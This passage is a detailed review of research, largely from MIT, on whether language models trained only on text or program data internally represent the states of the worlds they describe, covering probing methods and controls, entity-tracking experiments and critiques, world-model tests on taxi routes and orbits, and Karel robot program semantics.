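# MIT research on meaning and program semantics inside language models

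## Can a model trained only on text represent what the text describes?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word or symbol in a piece of text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers when its predictions are wrong. In the simplest version, the network receives only text, without pictures, objects or running programs. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a network can learn to represent what the text describes or only records which words tend to follow which.

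Three pieces of work at MIT addressed this question between 2021 and 2024. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tested whether language models internally represent the changing states of objects in a story. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard looked for representations of the states a small robot passes through as it runs a program. In a separate paper, Andreas argued that models also represent the people who write the text. The models in the experiments were small and are now old, but the dispute is over an argument that training on text alone cannot, in principle, teach meaning.

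### The argument from form

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to a communicative intent i that a speaker can use e to evoke. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. They define a second relation for the conventional meaning that an expression keeps across contexts. This relation also connects expressions to something outside language, because it must be possible to check a conventional meaning for truth against a model of the world. A language model's training data contain only expressions, so on this argument a learner could not recover either relation from them, even with more data of the same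 kind.

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages, but it could not build the catapult or pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

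Bender and Koller gave the bear request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give sensible advice, so the prediction that the octopus's replies must break down looks much weaker than it did in 2020. The claim about coconuts does not depend on that prediction, because nothing on the cable connects the word to the fruit, however good the replies are.

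Two narrower thought experiments are easier to turn into research. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and must then run a program and give the correct result. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on many unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests look absurdly unfair, but their point is that the training data leave out the ability being tested. They allowed an exception for unit tests inside the code, which matters for Jin and Rinard's experiments. The Java case suits experimenters because a program has an exact meaning, which is a function from inputs to outputs.

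A reply can start from the fact that people write text about situations, and those situations shape the text. In a summer-course talk, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) describes a story as the trace of a world passing through a series of states, under rules of physics and social life that are not rules of language. A good way to predict the next sentence, and perhaps the only fully reliable way, is to infer the current state, work out the next one and describe it. If so, the training data still contains the effects of the missing pairs (e, i), and a network trained to predict well might reconstruct some of what caused those effects.

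The MIT experiments measure how much of a situation a network recovers from form, and in that sense they are an empirical reply to Bender and Koller. Bender and Koller had already granted that models learn some useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Someone who holds their definition of meaning could accept every measurement and still deny that it concerns meaning, because an internal representation of a beaker is not a link to an actual beaker. But the experiments can overturn the stronger and more common belief that a network can learn nothing from text beyond word patterns.

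The field was about evenly split when this work began. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, 51% of those who took a side agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The figure rose to 67% for models that also have images or other data. The organisers asked people to use their own definition of "understand", so part of the split is surely over what the word means.

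### Reading facts out of hidden states

Experiments can avoid having to define "represent" by asking whether the numbers a model computes as it processes a text encode facts about the situation, for example that a door is now locked. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called the word's hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer using information from other words. It uses the final list for the last word to predict the next one.

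Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier separate from the language model. They collect texts whose facts they already know, run them through the unaltered language model, and save the hidden states. They train the classifier to predict a fact from the hidden state alone, then test it on new texts. Most of the probes in this work are linear, so they can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. The reason, according to Andreas, is that a large, flexible probe might learn to interpret the texts by itself, whereas a linear one can do little more than translate what the language model has already computed.

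A probe can score highly by learning the task itself, even if the model does not represent the property being tested. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can learn this way. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the neural network and 26.0 for the linear probe, although their part-of-speech scores were nearly identical.

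The control is still standard advice, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, presents it as the baseline for any claim from a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disagrees, arguing that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising and that simple probes are more likely to misjudge what a model has learned. A weak probe may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form, while a strong probe may do the work itself and lead researchers to credit the model. The second mistake is more serious for anyone trying to show that a model represents something. Random tags detect only one form of it, in which the probe memorises words. To detect a probe that has learned to follow a story, researchers need other comparisons, such as running the same probe on an untrained network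 or deliberately changing what the probe has to find.

The second gap is that the rest of the network may not use a fact, even when the probe has correctly found it in the hidden states. Andreas gives the example of a model whose hidden states encode that the singer Sting is not a police officer, but which answers yes when asked whether he is. To test whether the network uses a fact, researchers edit the hidden state to change that fact, let the model continue, and check whether its text changes to match. As a control, they make an edit of the same size in a random direction.

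Andreas's example concerns Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. In GPT-J, a fairly small, older model, he and his students took the hidden state for Pichai's name, subtracted the part that encoded working for Google and added the part for working for Apple. The model then wrote about Pichai as an Apple executive. When they had only typed that Pichai works for Apple, the model went on to describe him as the CEO of Google. The edit shows that the model uses the encoded information about his employer. But it left the representation of Google unchanged, and Andreas told his audience that the model would still name Pichai if asked who runs Google.

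### Maps, orreries and simulations

Such a model has some representation of who works where, but a change to one fact does not carry through to the others. Researchers often call an internal representation of a situation a "world model" if it can be used to answer questions about that situation, and they disagree about whether language models have one. Andreas proposes treating having a world model as a matter of degree, and compares three models of the solar system.

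A printed map of the solar system can show how large the planets are and how far each is from the sun. A reader can use it to work out many things nobody wrote down, such as how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, can show that, and turning its crank also shows when the planets will next line up or when the next eclipse will fall. Because the orbits are built into its gears, it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places unless someone takes it apart and recalculates every orbit. A full physical simulation can show this because it computes the forces among all the bodies, but it takes far more computation, and the user has to specify much more before starting.

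A language model's place on this scale depends on which questions its internal representation can answer and how much outside work it takes to get the answers. In August 2024, Andreas placed language models between the map and the orrery during ordinary text generation, and thought they might be starting to move further up when they had tools or room to write out intermediate steps. He compared the Pichai edit to cutting a piece out of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest to adjust. Melanie Mitchell reads the evidence in much the same way in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. She would class the ability to track who is doing what in a story as orrery-like, and knew of little evidence for anything like a detailed causal simulation.

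Andreas returned to the subject in *Language Models as World Models?*, a workshop talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the abstract, Andreas (2025) calls some of the dispute terminological and the most important questions empirical, but offers no new placement. The 2024 placement predates most of the models trained specifically to reason in intermediate steps, so it should not be taken as an assessment of current systems.

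### Good directions, bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024), Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues at MIT and Cornell propose a stricter standard than probes provide. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model recovers such a world if, after any sequence of moves, it allows exactly the continuations that the true state allows. Checking only the next move is inadequate because a model can pass without representing the world. For example, in a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high, a "model" that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are almost never full, yet it contains no information about the board.

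They therefore test whether a model allows the same continuations after routes that lead to the same state, which they call compression, and different continuations after routes that lead to different states, which they call distinction. In their main test case, they trained networks from scratch on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. Some networks were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets. The results were very good by the usual measures. Nearly every next turn was legal, 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible, and a linear probe on that model identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time, against 10% on an untrained network. But the same model scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. The street maps that the researchers reconstructed from each model's routes had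 streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing the blocks.

The best-known result from this work, a large drop in accuracy after a small disruption, is often described inaccurately. In the published experiment, there was a 1% chance at each turn that the researchers would replace the model's choice with another legal turn, after which it had to find a new way to the destination. The shortest-route model fell from 99% valid routes to 69% when the replacement turns were random, and to 66% when they were the ones it rated least likely. No streets were closed, although Vafa told MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The map that people tend to remember from the paper comes from the random-walk model, which stayed at about 99% in the 1% test and still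 produced 74% valid routes when the chance of a random detour was 75%.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and found an accurate street map. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe could identify the next intersection 89.2% of the time. The model also used the map. When they edited its hidden state to place the taxi at a different intersection, its next turn was right for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. Its errors came from losing track of position on long routes far from the destination, where the signal for the true intersection weakened and signals for others interfered. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The shortest-route model did badly on the same tests, scoring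 23.5% on the street probe, so the original verdict holds for that model, the one that collapsed. The random-walk model's tangled drawing reflected a fault in how it used its map, which someone who saw only its routes could easily mistake for a fault in the map itself.

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether good prediction carries over to new tasks. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow dataset) to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers and got a different one for each of five sets of solar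 systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares the network to Kepler, who could predict orbits, rather than to Newton, whose laws also applied to cannonballs and tides. The test is demanding, since a network could represent an orbit's state accurately and still fail to use that representation after fine-tuning. But it detects a failure to carry over to new tasks that a probe on the original task would miss.

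Researchers have had the same disagreement on a smaller scale about networks trained on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, now usually called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves and found that probes could recover the board from its hidden states. Many took this as evidence of an internal board model. Others, including Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, favour the explanation that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of disconnected rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues' result falls between the two views. They fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board and found that the networks often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves right.

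### Language as one part of a mind

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that more text is the way to close these gaps. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he points out that infants and mice model their surroundings without any language, and argues that language extends this ability but doesn't create it. He also cites the uneven performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 had a perfect score on a hard high-school mathematics contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Scores like these quickly go out of date, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

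Tenenbaum's alternative uses a language model as a translator. It turns a description, say of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table, into a probabilistic program, which is code that represents a situation and the uncertainty about it. The program then simulates a bump to the table. Its predictions of which blocks would fall, averaged over a few translations and a few simulations of each, matched people's judgements almost as well as those of an earlier version that worked from pictures. In Andreas's terms, Tenenbaum answers the question with a simulation outside the language model. In a newer prototype, the language model also proposes background knowledge before any code exists, for instance that stronger athletes probably try harder. This grants text a much larger role, but Tenenbaum doubts that a network trained on text will reason coherently with all it has absorbed.

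The MIT experiments therefore must answer three questions. Can a probe recover the state of the described situation from the model, once controls have ruled out that the probe computed the state itself? Does the model use that state when it generates text? And does the state stay coherent from one case to the next, unlike in the taxi model trained on shortest routes?

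## Tracking objects through a story: Li, Nye and Andreas (2021)

Suppose a story mentions a chest that contains only an old key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key." The chest is now empty. This fact is unstated, but it limits what can happen next. You could unlock a door or walk away, but you couldn't take an apple out of the chest. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether a language model's hidden states encode unstated consequences like this one.

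### Information states

Li, Nye and Andreas took their definition of a situation from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to what a listener knows. A situation is a description of a small world that settles every proposition about the objects in it, such as locked(door) or contains(chest, key). A text rarely settles all of them, so it leaves a set of possible situations, called the information state. A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in every situation in the set, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes contains(chest, key) true and contains(chest, apple) false, but leaves it unknown whether someone has eaten the apple.

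### Beakers and text adventures

The experiments used two sets of texts, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of seven beakers in a fixed form ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix the liquids. Because the text gives all the contents at the start, only one situation is possible at any point. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player walks between rooms, opens doors and moves things. Some propositions about the game are unknown because the player hasn't seen everything. The game software records what is true but not what a player could have worked out, so the researchers trained a separate language model to estimate this and marked a proposition as unknown when the estimate was uncertain.

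Li and colleagues studied BART, which has 139 million parameters, and T5, which has 220 million. Both consist of an encoder, which turns a text into hidden states, and a decoder, which writes a continuation from them. Both had already been pretrained on a large general body of text. They then fine-tuned the models to continue the Alchemy and TextWorld texts. This training never included the state of the beakers or rooms, but tracking it could help a model predict what comes next. As Andreas points out, the instructions never include anything impossible, such as emptying an empty beaker.

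After fine-tuning, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on its hidden states. The probe has three parts, and a text encodes a proposition φ if

cls(embed(φ), loc(φ, E(x))) = I(φ).

Here x is the text so far and E(x) is the encoder's list of hidden states for it. The proposition embedder, embed, writes φ as an English sentence ("the second beaker has 3 red"), runs it through the same encoder and averages the resulting hidden states. The localizer, loc, selects the hidden states in E(x) where the information might be and averages those too. In Alchemy, it selects the hidden states for the words that describe the beaker's initial contents. In TextWorld, it selects those for every mention of the relevant objects. The classifier, cls, is the only part that needs training. It compares the two averages and labels φ true, false or unknown. I(φ) is the correct label in the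 information state.

In Alchemy, the probe predicts a beaker's final contents from the hidden states for the opening words about it. This can only work because BART's and T5's encoders use later words when they encode earlier ones. Most current models process text from left to right, so their hidden states for the opening description can't contain information about a later instruction.

### What the probe recovered

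Li and colleagues scored the probe in two ways. Entity exact match is the share of objects, or pairs of objects, for which the probe gets every fact right. State exact match is the share of whole situations for which it gets every fact right. All figures below are percentages.

| Source of the answers | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, state | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
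| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| BART, pretrained only | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Best network without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Best untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
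| Guess the most frequent final state, with no language model | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The high entity scores are less impressive given how well simple guesses do. In Alchemy, T5 scores 75.5%, only about 11 points above an untrained network and 13 above guessing that nothing changed. In TextWorld, it scores 96.9%, which is 15 points above guessing without a language model.

State exact match is much lower because a single wrong beaker makes the whole state count as wrong. With seven beakers and a 75.5% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.755⁷, or about 14%. T5 scored 14.3%. The close match is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts 13% for BART, which scored 7.6%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every beaker, and they aren't. On BART, the probe got 13.3% of the beakers that ended as they began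 wrong, compared with 44.6% of those that had changed.

Most of what the probe recovered came from pretraining on general text rather than from fine-tuning. The probe got 74.1% of beakers right using a pretrained T5 with no fine-tuning, but did no better than guessing that nothing had changed when it used a network fine-tuned without pretraining. Fine-tuning did help the probe get every beaker in a situation right, raising T5's score on that measure in Alchemy from 4.3% to 14.3%.

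When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a full BART decoder trained to write out the final state, they recovered 53.5% of Alchemy situations in full, compared with 0% from an untrained encoder. The encoder may hold much more information than the linear probe recovered. The decoder is also a large network, though, and may have learned to do some of the tracking itself.

### Where the information sits

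Li and colleagues trained separate probes on single words to find out where the model stores a beaker's state. In Alchemy, the probe on the colour word in the beaker's own opening description did best, while probes on any word about a different beaker barely beat the 32.4% scored by always guessing the most frequent state. This is good evidence that the probes weren't relying only on general information about the text.

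In TextWorld, Li, Nye and Andreas paired each object at random with another one in the same story and tried to read the first object's state from mentions of the second, such as the state of a chest from mentions of a key. T5's entity score fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%, and BART's from 91.3% to 88.9%. The encoder may spread information about the whole scene over all the objects in it, or many of the facts may be so predictable that it hardly matters which object's mentions the probe uses.

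### Splicing two texts

To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues edited the hidden states. They wrote two texts that start with the same beakers. The first ends with an instruction to empty the first beaker, and the second ends with an instruction to empty the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's hidden states for the words describing the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second text. No real text produced this mixture, but if the hidden states encode what is in the beakers, it should represent a world in which both are empty.

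The decoder then generated the next instruction from the spliced states, and the researchers counted how often it made sense after both texts, meaning that it didn't drain, pour from or mix either of the emptied beakers. For T5 this happened 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings, since each of those texts leaves one of the two beakers full and the model may well use it. For BART the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The edit therefore changed the models' output in the direction the researchers had predicted.

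### The case that Alchemy is too easy

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed these results and found that most of Alchemy needs no tracking. Of the beakers the probe had to judge, 62.7% were the same as at the start. Another 24.9% had become empty, often because of an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which reveals the answer regardless of what the beaker held before. The remaining 12.4% had changed and still contained something. The probe was right on 3.1% of these, compared with 86.8% of the rest.

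The original paper's error analysis fits this well. When the probe on BART got a beaker wrong, it always predicted either the beaker's initial contents (36.8% of errors) or an empty beaker (63.2%). A probe would make these errors if the hidden states recorded little more than whether someone had drained the beaker.

Kim and Schuster raise similar objections to the other experiments. Some TextWorld facts never vary, such as the chest of drawers being in the bedroom. Even for the facts that do vary, Kim and Schuster could get 88.5% right by giving the most common answer from the training data, which makes the probe's 96.9% less impressive. In the splice, the deciding instruction always drained a beaker completely. The word "drain" could have affected the model's encoding of the beaker's description without the model representing how much liquid was in the beaker. Ruling this out would require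 repeating the splice with instructions that don't reveal the result, such as pouring part of one beaker into another.

In his 2024 talk, Andreas conceded much of this. He said that a model that only remembered whether each beaker had been the object of the word "empty" would often predict the right state. He also doubted that anyone can sharply distinguish a very good model of how words relate from a simulation of the world they describe. In defence of the work, he said that none of the word-level shortcuts his group had tried quite matched the probe's accuracy.

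That is a weak defence of the Alchemy score. By Kim and Schuster's count, a method that only got the unchanged and empty beakers right would score 87.6%, above the probe's 75.5%. The probe didn't need any real tracking to reach its score, and its 3.1% on the harder cases suggests that it found almost none. The splice is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model uses whatever an instruction changes in its representation of a beaker.

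### Boxes instead of beakers

Kim and Schuster designed a test without these shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. No operation simply empties a box. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains" and gets credit only for naming exactly the right objects. As a baseline, the researchers randomly chose up to three of the objects mentioned together with the box.

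GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated what the boxes had contained at the start, as did versions of T5 trained to follow instructions. Of the models in the main comparison, only one from the GPT-3.5 series consistently beat the baseline, and it was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Kim and Schuster also took the T5 model that Li and colleagues had used and fine-tuned it on the boxes task, and it became nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. An identical network without pretraining, trained on the same examples, almost always answered that the box was empty. Pretraining on text evidently helped T5 learn to track objects.

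The GPT-3.5 models differed from GPT-3 mainly in that they were trained on a lot of computer code, and a version trained without human feedback also did well. Kim and Schuster suggested that code teaches tracking because a programmer has to keep track of what each variable holds. OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) repeated the comparison with open models, pairing ordinary ones with versions trained further on code. Code clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but gains were small in the smallest Llama 2 and in Gemma. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently help.

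The code versions had also trained for longer, and the comparison didn't include models trained for the same extra time on ordinary text. The mathematics results are some evidence against longer training as the explanation, but most of those models were trained on far less extra data.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the boxes test makes tracking look harder than it is. Few people could follow 12 operations on seven boxes without taking notes. They wrote short stories about someone tidying a room, in which she might put a postcard in a drawer and later move it to a box. They then checked whether a model gave a higher probability to her taking the postcard from the right place than from the wrong one. On a comparable timed test, people chose correctly 79.3% of the time. A model with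 only 410 million parameters reached a similar level, and one with 12 billion scored 89.6%. Replacing the objects with made-up words, or with unlikely things such as a volcano, hardly changed the scores.

These results weaken the idea that tracking needs a very large model. They don't settle whether it needs code, because all the models had some code in their training data, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge. In the published example stories, the sentence that last moves the object names its new container or refers to it directly, so a model can find that sentence and ignore the rest. The boxes test is harder in this respect, because a model has to combine several sentences to say what a box contains.

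### Two ways to keep track of a shuffle

These scores don't show how a model gets its answer. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated this with a simpler task. They trained models to report the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 shuffles. The task is artificial, but computer scientists have shown that many other tracking problems can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects.

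The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one by one. A quicker method is to group them, because a₀a₁a₂a₃ gives the same result as (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). One layer of the network can combine neighbouring pairs, the next can combine pairs of pairs, and so on, so 100 shuffles take about seven layers. The intermediate results are longer and longer combined shuffles, and the network doesn't need to work out where the objects were after each step.

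Some of the models learned this method. Others began with a shortcut based on swaps of two objects. Any shuffle can be built from such swaps, and the number needed for a given shuffle is either always odd or always even. These models first computed which it was, which ruled out half of the possible orders, and then used grouping to find the right one. They tended to do worse on long sequences.

The researchers identified the methods partly by changing the first shuffle in a sequence, then copying back hidden states from the original run to see which ones restored the original answer. The stretch of text they had to copy grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected with grouping. They found no sign of step-by-step tracking. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. The researchers leave open whether models do anything similar when they read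 a story.

### Do pretrained models follow the changes at all?

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including Kim and Schuster, took up that question in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. They tested three pretrained models on the boxes task, mainly Code Llama with 13 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. These models read from left to right, so they can't go back and revise the description of a box as BART and T5 could. They would have to keep a running record as they read or work out the answer at the end.

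The researchers trained linear probes on the last word before the answer, the "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, each object was in. Another predicted only whether each object was in the box that the sentence asked about. Counting only objects that the text had mentioned, the first set's accuracy stayed below 30% in Code Llama, where chance is about 12%. The second set reached almost 90%, where chance is about 50%. That 90% overstates how well the probes did, because most objects are not in the box. They identified 63% of the objects that were in it, and 57% of the objects they identified as being in the box were there.

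So Code Llama had information about the box in question but apparently not about the full set of boxes. Llama 3.1 gave a similar result. The researchers also found no running record at the end of each operation. They then tested whether the model goes through a box's earlier states layer by layer once it's clear which box matters. If it did, the earlier states should be easiest to read in earlier layers, but they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant pieces of text all at once, only after the question appears.

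The evidence is limited because Code Llama did poorly at the task in this set-up. Its best score for any number of operations was 28.5%, even when the researchers left out empty boxes, and a model that usually fails may not show how a successful one works. Linear probes could also have missed a record stored in a more complicated form. But the researchers then edited the hidden states, which gave them a prediction they could test.

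They found that when a text says to remove an object, the model marks the object's name with a "remove tag", which makes the model less likely to name that object later. When they erased the tag at the object's name, the model often named the object again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model was therefore treating the object as gone from everywhere, not just from one box. This is close to what Kim and Schuster had suspected about "drain" in Alchemy. The original boxes task couldn't reveal this behavior because it has only one of each object, so an object removed from its box is gone from the whole scene.

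Tang and colleagues wrote new texts in which the difference matters. In one kind, the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is no hat. Code Llama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama 3.1 in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and the text removed one, Code Llama left out the other pill in 56% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 27%. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of these failures. In a third kind, the text removed a peach from one box and later put it in another. Code Llama left the peach out in 62% of cases but Llama 3.1 in only 1%, so the larger model must have some way of overriding the tag when an object returns.

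## Learning what robot programs do: Jin and Rinard (2023–2024)

People can argue about what a story about beakers or boxes implies, but a programming language fixes what every command in a program does, so a computer can work out the correct state after each one. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, therefore took a program's meaning to be its trace, the sequence of states it passes through as it runs. If s₀ is the starting state and cᵢ is the i-th command, then

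sᵢ = exec(cᵢ, sᵢ₋₁),

where exec carries out one command. They asked whether a model that reads only the starting state, the commands and the final state comes to represent the states in between.

The work changed substantially between its first version, in May 2023, and its publication at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. The 2023 model was trained on a million programs averaging 2.5 commands, and the probe tested only for the direction the robot was facing. The 2024 version used longer programs, more features of the state, stronger probes and a second control. The figures below are from the 2024 version unless noted.

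### A robot with five commands

Karel is a teaching language, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The experiments used an 8 × 8 grid and five commands. The command move takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, turnLeft and turnRight rotate it 90 degrees, and putMarker and pickMarker leave and collect a marker. The programs had no loops or conditions, so the robot carried out the commands in order.

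Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each on five random grids. Each training text consisted of the five starting grids and the five final grids, with one symbol per square, followed by the program. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next symbol in these texts, which contained no English, no ordinary code, and no grids from partway through a program.

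To test the model, Jin and Rinard gave it new pairs of grids and let it write a program by choosing the most probable command at each step. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. Training went through three phases. At first the model produced repetitive output. Then it learned the syntax and wrote varied programs that mostly didn't work. In the last phase, more of its programs were correct, reaching 92.4% by the end.

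### What the probes recovered

The researchers averaged the model's hidden states across layers as it wrote each command, then trained probes on these averages to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. Their measure, semantic content, combines the probes' accuracy on all three. For the current state, meaning the state after the command the model is about to write, a linear probe scored 63.2%. Small neural networks with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%.

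Much of the gap comes from the robot's direction. After five commands, the linear probe gave the right direction 51.5% of the time and the two-layer probe 87.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model evidently stores direction in a form that a weighted sum can't easily recover, a problem critics of weak probes had warned about.

Semantic content rose during training along with the share of correct programs. In the 2023 version, a linear fit between the two explained 96.8% of the variation. Any two things that improve during training will tend to correlate, so this shows that the representation and the skill developed at about the same time, but not that either caused the other.

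Jin and Rinard also found that the model wrote shorter programs than those it was trained on, averaging about 1.6 commands against 2.5 in the 2023 version. Leaving out a turnLeft followed by a turnRight without breaking the program seems to require some knowledge that the two turns cancel out. But Jin and Rinard acknowledge that part of the difference comes from how the model chose commands. Any particular short program appears more often in random data than any particular long one, so always choosing the most probable command favours short programs.

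### Changing what the commands mean

The high scores have another possible explanation, which Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis. The hidden states might contain only the grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute the commands itself. Hewitt and Liang's random tags can't test for this, because random labels would destroy the step-by-step structure that lets a probe follow a program.

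Jin and Rinard instead kept the model, its programs and its hidden states the same, recalculated every trace as if the commands meant something else, and trained new probes to predict the new traces from those hidden states. If the hidden states hold only a list of commands, a probe should learn to execute the commands under the new meanings as easily as under the old ones. If they hold the robot's actual states, the new probes should do worse.

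Jin and Rinard tried two sets of new meanings for the commands. "Flip" swaps left and right. In "adversarial", `turnRight` moves the robot, `move` turns it left, `turnLeft` turns it right, and the two marker commands also become turns. A robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby would carry out `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft` as follows:

| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
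| turnRight | Turns to face east | Turns to face west | Moves one square north |
| move | Moves one square east | Moves one square west | Turns to face west |
| turnLeft | Turns to face north | Turns to face north | Turns to face north |
| Result | One square east, facing north | One square west, facing north | One square north, facing north |

The new probes did worse in every case.

| Probe | Semantic content, original meanings | Drop under flip (points) | Drop under adversarial (points) |
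|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 1.7 | 6.2 |

The small flip drops alone aren't a problem, because a flipped robot's path is usually the mirror image of the original. A probe that finds the true state can therefore learn to reflect it, and a more powerful probe can do so more easily.

Jin and Rinard raised more serious problems with both controls in a later paper. The adversarial task may be harder than the original one. Under the original meanings, the marker commands never affect the robot's position or direction, so a probe doesn't need to account for them, but under the new meanings every command matters. Flip is a fairer comparison, but the model's input includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. This helps a probe trained to predict the original trace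 more than one trained to predict the flipped trace.

An experiment in the 2024 paper suggests that this leak matters. The researchers replaced the final grids with empty ones and had the model process programs they supplied. The flip difference for the current state shrank to between 0.1 and 0.4 points, depending on the probe, while the adversarial difference was still between 7.0 and 12.5. So without the leak, the flip control, which is the fairer one, barely distinguished the two hypotheses. The adversarial control still did, but it might just be harder. Jin and Rinard point out that with the linear probe, even the flip difference grew as the model improved, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

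### A better control

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out to fix this. Let M be the real Karel world and M′ one in which the commands have different meanings. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy of a probe that looks for the states of world B in a model trained on text from world A. The contribution of what the model learned from M is then

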